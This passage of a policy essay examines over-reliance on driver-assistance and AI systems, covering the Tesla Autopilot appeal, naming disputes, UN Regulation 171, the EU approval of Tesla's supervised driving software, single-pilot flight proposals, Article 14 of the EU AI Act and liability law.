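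The Chamber is right that the duty comes from the feature, but the duty is reasonable because a car that steers itself makes it easier to look away, so it needs safeguards that other cars do not. The Chamber replies that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless people. That comparison is less convincing because Tesla's manual describes the cruise control in Autopilot as designed for "driving comfort and convenience" and not for avoiding collisions. Tesla could also have reduced its liability without leaving Autopilot out, by stopping Autosteer from working on the roads its manual excluded.

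The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages. Florida reserves these for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. The foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was neither, because the company followed industry standards, kept improving its safeguards and was less to blame than McGee. A Florida appeals court gave similar reasons in 2025 when it refused to let the family of the driver killed at Delray Beach seek punitive damages from Tesla. Bloom treated that case as different because it had not reached trial, but the foundation points out that the family had already finished gathering evidence.

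That decision is probably Tesla's best argument against any punishment. Tesla's compliance with SAE's guidance is a weaker argument, because a Level 2 classification does not show that Tesla monitored drivers well enough.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a third brief, which Alabama and Georgia joined. He argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation, and asked the court to rule for Tesla, order a new trial or at least reduce the award. Electrek reports that his fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 about three weeks earlier from a political committee tied to a firm that lobbies for Tesla. The journalist who first reported the timing cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can show the donation was related to Tesla.

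### The plaintiffs' answer and the possible outcomes

The plaintiffs counter that McGee's recklessness was foreseeable. They told Bloom that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Tesla could be liable if it was a substantial cause of the crash, even if it was not the main one. They also argued that Tesla had known since the 2016 Williston crash that drivers were misusing Autopilot, but put off fixing the problem until 2023 so that its cars could collect more data and increase its profits. Tesla denies acting recklessly and says it kept refining its warnings.

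The plaintiffs agree with Bloom that the limit on punitive damages is calculated from the full $129 million. Tesla's supporters say it should be calculated from the $42.57 million that Tesla owes in compensation. They cite a 2023 tobacco case in which the jury found the company half responsible for a $300,000 loss, and Florida's Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share. The Chamber adds that under Bloom's method, a company 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

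The tobacco case gives Tesla a good chance of a reduction. The foundation goes further and says the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome if the compensation stays the same.

| Appeal court's decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages ($ million) | Tesla's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold them in full | 200.00 | 242.57 |
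| Limit them to three times Tesla's compensation | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Limit them to the same amount as Tesla's compensation | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Remove them | 0 | 42.57 |

The court could also rule that Tesla is not liable or order a new trial. Tesla told Bloom that it was entitled to a new trial if the evidence failed to support just one of the theories that went to the jury. Its strong reply on braking could therefore matter even if the appeal judges accept the other two criticisms of the design. The appeal was still at the written-argument stage in July 2026.

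If the award is upheld in full, Tesla will pay 188 per cent of the loss from this crash. The hypothetical carmaker that chose how strictly to monitor its drivers would be too cautious if it paid that share of the loss from every crash. But a carmaker considers what it expects to pay across all crashes, including those where nobody sues or a jury finds in its favour.

### Other trials and settlements

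Tesla won the two earlier Autopilot trials in California. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her Model S into a kerb on a city street. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

The other trial, in Riverside County that October, was the first over a death. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a motorway and hit a tree, killing him and seriously injuring his two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could be sure Autopilot was on. The jury voted nine to three, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the decision as an easy one.

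In Benavides, Tesla could not dispute that Autopilot had been on during the drive, and its records showed that the driver had a long history of inattention. The victims were bystanders who had accepted no on-screen terms and had no part in supervising the car. Any of these differences from the other two trials could explain the verdict, so three trials are too few to show that juries in general have turned against Tesla.

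Settlements like the one with Walter Huang's family make the pattern harder to see, because without a trial the public learns less about what the company knew. In September 2025, the month after the Benavides verdict, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. A Tesla on Autopilot had hit his father's pickup from behind on a Californian motorway in 2019. The terms of that settlement are confidential.

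### The crash in Katy, Texas

Drivers can also wrongly blame the software, as one did after a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. His Tesla Model 3 went down a residential street at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila in her front room.

The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the software by fully pressing the accelerator (Condon; Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). He may still have believed what he told the police, because drivers sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake. Either way, a design that keeps drivers attentive might not have prevented the crash. NHTSA opened its own investigation.

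McGee had his foot on the accelerator too, and Tesla argued that this had overridden Autopilot. But he never pressed the pedal more than a fifth of the way down, and the car kept steering for him until just before the crash. Vehicle records helped Tesla's case in Katy but damaged it in Key Largo. Courts need such records because drivers and companies both have reasons to describe events in their own favour.

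### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged Tesla's advertising of its software from May 2021 onward. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not make such trips then, and still could not when the DMV announced its decision in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

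After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that November that the names were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed its other product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

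In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. The change probably cost Tesla little, because a month earlier it had stopped including automated steering with new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers who wanted that feature had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

The DMV got Tesla to change its wording without having to prove that the wording had caused a crash, which had been the hardest part of Benavides. But Tesla had used the disputed names for years and lost no days of sales over them. A company that expects no penalty beyond having to change its wording has little reason to choose a modest name at the start.

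Buyers are also suing Tesla over its self-driving claims. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. If Tesla wins, each buyer would have to sue alone, which would rarely be worth the cost.

### German rulings

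A Munich court had reached a similar conclusion about the names in July 2020, in a case brought by a German association that polices unfair competition. The court barred Tesla from advertising its cars in Germany with phrases including "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving", because they suggested that the cars could drive themselves. Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla had taken the name "Autopilot" from aviation, and asked whether "Autobahn" was misleading too. His reply does not answer the objection Christopher Hart of the NTSB had made after the Williston crash, that pilots know which tasks an autopilot leaves to them and the public may not.

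In 2022 a Munich court ordered Tesla to refund most of the €112,000 a customer had paid for a Model X, Der Spiegel reported. A technical report had found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles and sometimes braked for no reason. Tesla said Autopilot was not designed for city traffic. The court replied that drivers could not be expected to keep switching it on and off for different roads, because this would distract them.

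### What drivers infer from a name

The best-known evidence on system names comes from a survey the IIHS published in 2019. The IIHS asked roughly 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe when using Level 2 systems, which were identified by name but not by maker. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four names, which included Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

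The IIHS chose which names people saw, so these differences are not due to the kind of person who buys each brand. But many people would have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and might have been responding to its reputation. In addition, the survey measured what people believed, not how they drove.

A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found less confusion, with 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thinking that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Bloom called this a significant number. Even a small minority matters when a company sells millions of cars. NHTSA concluded that the name Autopilot could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other makers tended to use more cautious words such as "assist".

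None of this proves that the name caused the Key Largo crash. Cummings admitted she had no data showing that the name confused Tesla's customers, and McGee said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched online videos about its features, including one in which Tesla's drivers kept their hands off the wheel. Over three months, the car had also usually steered itself well and had let him restart Autopilot after every lockout. That experience may have influenced him more than the name did.

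## 2020 to 2026: rules against over-reliance in cars, aircraft and AI

Courts deal with over-reliance case by case, after a crash, but lawmakers and regulators can act before a product goes on sale. Their recent rules cover the user's attention, the maker's claims, the system's design or liability, and some cover several of these.

| Rule | What it mainly acts on | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
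| EU duty to fit distraction warnings | Attention | New models from July 2024, all new vehicles from July 2026 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Attention, claims and design | September 2024 |
| China's limits on advertising driver assistance | Claims | April 2025 |
| China's draft standard for Level 2 systems | Attention and design | Proposed for 2027 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Claims and liability | Full effect planned for the second half of 2027 |
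| EU Product Liability Directive | Liability | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Design and awareness | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

### Warnings to inattentive drivers

Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, every new car, van, lorry and bus must now warn distracted drivers, whether or not the vehicle can steer itself. It must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or six seconds at lower speeds. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on when they next start the vehicle. The system may keep only the data it needs and may not share that data with third parties, which addresses much of the privacy objection to cabin cameras.

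UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) specifically covers Level 2 systems. Many countries apply it, including those of the EU, but the United States does not. The regulation warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less, so it requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows the latest the car may respond if the driver looks away and doesn't look back.

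| What the car must do | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to look at the road | 5 seconds | 181 metres |
| Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 289 metres |
| Tell the driver to take control | 13 seconds | 469 metres |
| Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 650 metres |

Makers can respond sooner, but a car that covers 650 metres with nobody watching the road still complies. The regulation also lets the car treat a driver as attentive again after a 0.2-second glance at the road, if the maker considers that sufficient in the situation. Ford's software used the same five-second timer in San Antonio, and a 0.2-second glance reset it. Regulation 171 requires makers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, which might have caught that driver, but it leaves the details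 to them. Euro NCAP's voluntary tests set specific figures.

Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for up to five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm that they are watching the road. Draft amendments from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would let cars omit the request to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Cars would then have to rely more on monitoring the driver's eyes.

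The United States has no equivalent standard. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to research driver monitoring within three years, including its use against "automation complacency", and to write a rule if it found one necessary. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA, asking it to require all new Level 2 cars to have the driver monitoring improvements the NTSB had requested from Ford. The NTSB closed its 2020 requests for a monitoring standard as "acceptable action", so it evidently thought NHTSA had made some progress. That work has not yet given buyers any protection.

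Senators Markey and Blumenthal proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act in 2025. It would make companies define the conditions in which their automated vehicles can operate, and stop the vehicles from operating outside those conditions.

### Names and advertising

Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers from misleading customers in manuals, videos and website material about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation. Its introduction adds that advertising should not use terms that national authorities have found misleading, but this is weaker because the introduction gives the reasons for the regulation, not its requirements.

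Tesla's driver-assistance software went on sale in the Netherlands in April 2026 as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister backed quick approval across the EU that October, and that Tesla offered to change the name. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, has since approved the name Tesla Assisted Driving for the car's display, the manual and all other information for drivers.

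California's Department of Motor Vehicles spent almost five years getting Tesla to stop using the name Autopilot in the state. In Europe, Tesla gave up a more ambitious name within months, while it needed governments' votes. The two cases differ in other ways, but a regulator probably has more influence over a company that is still waiting for permission to sell.

China acted after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in March 2025, killing three students. The car's driver-assistance software had been on until seconds before the impact. Less than three weeks later, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such software could do and to stop testing unfinished versions on customers. In September 2025 it published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, which would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes.

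Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further by making it a crime for companies to use certain protected terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. It is also a crime for them to market such a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without supervision. These offences matter most for Level 2 cars, because none of them can qualify as self-driving under the Act.

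Rules about names can affect what buyers believe about a car on the first day, but the Key Largo case suggested that they have less influence on what owners learn from driving it over the next few months.

### Design rules and Tesla's European approval

Regulation 171 requires makers to take "effective measures" against reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a company seeking approval under it has to plan for drivers who don't follow instructions. Tesla, by contrast, argued in American courts that drivers were responsible for following its instructions.

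However, some of the detailed requirements are mild. A maker is required to lock a driver out for the rest of the journey only if the car has begun a safe stop more than once because the driver was inattentive. George McGee was locked out 23 times before the Key Largo crash for lesser lapses than this.

Tesla's system does not meet all existing rules, so the company applied through an EU procedure for new technology. The applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as the rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally, others can accept that approval, and a committee of all 27 member states votes on whether to allow it throughout the EU.

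On 10 April 2026, after 18 months of tests, the RDW gave Tesla its first European approval for the software. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported for Reuters that wider use of the software is central to Tesla's growth strategy.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explained that the system departs from current law by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads as well as motorways. The car can also follow the speed of other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the limit. Traficom's overall view was positive, and it did not dispute that the system could prevent accidents. But it described monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management".

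Traficom was concerned about how well this would work in an emergency. A driver who sees a mistake must first move their hands to the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. The software can also react faster than a person, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. Bainbridge had made a similar point about industrial computers in 1983. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicle technology, told WardsAuto that it is difficult for drivers to re-engage after a long period of reduced involvement.

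The RDW based its case for approval partly on how strictly the car monitors its driver. In its first explanation, the RDW said this made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said only that the system was "at least as safe". The second claim is enough for approval, but it gives less support to the idea that the software makes drivers safer.

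In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, asked the RDW for evidence that the software adds any benefit beyond the emergency braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked how the RDW had assessed over-reliance after days, weeks or months of use. An 18-month test programme with professional drivers may reveal little about an owner who has stopped expecting the software to make mistakes.

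In a general reply to its critics, the RDW said it had not simply trusted Tesla. It said it had spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests, had its data experts check Tesla's statistics, and made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. But it said it could not always give details, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

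The RDW said that by June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software "without any relevant incidents". At the rates in Tesla's North American data, drivers would have about three major collisions over that distance with the software on and about eight driving manually. Having no major collisions would therefore be encouraging. But the RDW did not explain what it counted as relevant, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones.

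### The dispute over speeding

Regulation 171 bars makers from letting drivers set a default speed above the detected limit. Tesla's approved system let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the limit, though on motorways the car could not exceed the national maximum. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, the car could do 120 km/h, where it would have 2.25 times as much energy to release in a crash as at 80 km/h.

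Tesla argued that drivers needed this flexibility because the software sometimes misreads a limit, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the margin also let drivers speed deliberately, and that speeding was already very common in Finland. In September, ETSC said the feature broke both UN and EU rules (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

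Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November the RDW approved a cut in the speed margin to 10 per cent. Tesla requested the change itself, which suggests it never needed a margin anywhere near 50 per cent to deal with misread signs. Even 10 per cent seems hard to reconcile with the regulation if drivers can still set it as a default.

Italy's acceptance in November brought the number of countries supporting Tesla to 12, Prior reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). Approval needs 15 of the 27 EU countries, which must also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says the committee may vote on 15 December. On 2 December, Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes first.

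The vote also affects other carmakers. If the Commission authorises the exemption, it has to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Every carmaker could then sell hands-free systems of this kind. The level of supervision that the committee accepts as adequate from Tesla's drivers could become the industry standard.

### Flying with fewer pilots

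Airliners fly with at least two pilots at the controls. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault worked on designs in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Airlines could then operate some long flights with fewer pilots. Airbus developed the idea with Cathay Pacific, though the airline said it had not committed to using it.

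The manufacturers argued that the cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that better automation could support the one pilot on duty. A system could also check that this pilot was awake and well, and call the other one if not. Airlines would save money and depend less on a limited supply of pilots. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, replied that the purpose was to cut costs and that no current technology can replace the safeguard of a second pilot in the cockpit.

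Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of flying with only one pilot in the cockpit. In June 2025 it concluded that nobody could sufficiently show this would be as safe as flying with two, at least with current cockpits. The concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and the grogginess of a pilot woken in an emergency. EASA turned its attention to technology that could make two-pilot flights safer.

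Research on automation bias only partly supports the unions. A second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, and two pilots at the controls did not save Air France 447. However, a lone pilot facing the same alarms would have had even less chance of sorting them out, and a second pilot is most clearly valuable when the first collapses. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a safeguard. Uber faced no such requirement when it went from two operators to one in its self-driving cars.

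In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or team up with them, and how to design these systems around human abilities. Aviation already had rule 25.1302 on foreseeable pilot error and the 2020 US Act on realistic response times. The new guidance deals with software whose behaviour comes from data, which makes it harder for a pilot to know where the software will fail.

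### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients. The article gives most of the duties to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people who do this must be able to:

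- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system would therefore have to choose and support the doctors who check it, while the manufacturer would have to make checking possible.

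Article 14 does not apply directly to most cars and aircraft. The Act lists EU laws on vehicles and civil aviation in Section B of an annex, and most of its requirements do not bind the products those laws cover. The EU is meant to add corresponding requirements to each industry's laws instead. This avoids giving carmakers two sets of rules and two regulators, but EU drivers get no protection under Article 14 until the EU updates its rules for cars.

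The original deadline for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as medical devices.

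The amendment weakened other protections too. It moved machinery into Section B, so industrial robots will follow their own sector's rules. Companies now only have to support staff who use AI in learning about it, whereas before they had to ensure, as far as they could, that those staff knew enough.

A system on the market before its deadline can also stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave a poor interface alone, since a major improvement would bring the whole product under the rules.

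### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because a government that might otherwise have to abandon a faulty algorithm can cite an official's oversight to justify keeping it, and the official can then take the blame when it fails.

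The same reasoning applies to supervised driving. Regulators would not approve Tesla's software to drive alone, but they approved it with a driver whose supervision is the main safeguard. If drivers cannot supervise well enough, the approval depends on a safeguard that is weaker than it looks, while the driver is still responsible for every mistake.

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it suits the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the justification. EASA treated the proposal for a lone pilot in much the same way.

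In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Over-reliance also depends on working conditions that the provider does not control, such as how many cases an employee must check per hour. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that someone was not aware enough of a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should draw on current research and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

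Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its requirements. Providers must also manage risks, test their systems and make them accurate and robust, so they cannot lawfully sell a bad product just because a person will oversee it. Article 14 also requires them to consider foreseeable misuse. Removing human oversight is not obviously better, since someone whom a system wrongly refuses a loan needs a person who can reverse the decision.

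This reply is convincing for a loan officer, who has time to read the application, but much less so for anyone who must react within seconds. Awareness also doesn't prevent every kind of error. In Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Article 14 may therefore help people question a recommendation, but there is little reason to expect it to help them notice a missing alarm.

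### Who is liable

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driver's seat of a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is the "user in charge". This person generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. Another body, usually the maker, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives.

The immunity has limits. Users must stay fit to drive and respond when the car signals them to take over, and they become responsible again once the time allowed for the handover has passed. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a 2018 law, injured people can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the maker.

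A car qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. This prevents a company from taking credit for a self-driving car while leaving a human supervisor to take the blame. But a company can avoid these responsibilities by selling a Level 2 system, whose driver gets no immunity. Mercedes has already switched its S-Class to a Level 2 system. The Act could therefore encourage makers to keep capable systems at Level 2, and its limits on marketing may be the main deterrent.

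The EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers Level 2 cars. It treats software as a product, which is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This would help claimants in cases like Key Largo, where Tesla said that crash data did not exist.

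The directive also treats bystanders differently than Florida law does. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under the directive, a maker whose defective product helped cause an injury owes the victim full compensation, even if a driver was also at fault. The maker can then try to recover part of the money from the driver. An injured driver may still receive less because of their own carelessness. The directive therefore gives the strongest protection to people outside the car, who had no say in how anyone supervised it.

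### Evidence that the rules work

So far, most of the evidence covers how companies responded to the rules, not whether fewer people were hurt. In Europe, Tesla renamed its software and lowered its speed margin. The lower margin should make crashes less severe however drivers behave. Nobody has shown that the new name makes drivers more attentive.

The EU's distraction warnings have covered all new vehicles only since July 2026, so any effect on casualties will take years to appear. Drivers can also turn the warnings off, so researchers will need to know how many do. Britain's Act and Article 14 have no results to measure yet. Fatal aviation accidents are so rare that even a good rule may have no visible effect on the statistics. EASA's study of reduced crews had a clearer effect, because it stopped a change that nobody could show was safe.

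European countries accepted Tesla's supervised driving system at different times, so researchers could compare crashes among the same models before and after each country's decision. They could do the same when Tesla tightens its monitoring or lowers its speed margin. The RDW already receives monthly reports, but outside researchers would need access to the data.

The United States is further from being able to do this. In 2017 the NTSB asked for makers to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on, and for cars to record enough data to explain a crash. In April 2026 it closed those requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced some of them. It now asks NHTSA to require cars to record driver alerts and system faults, and to notify their makers of serious crashes. It did not repeat the request for mileage, so even if NHTSA agrees, researchers would still be unable to calculate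 crash rates from the federal reports.
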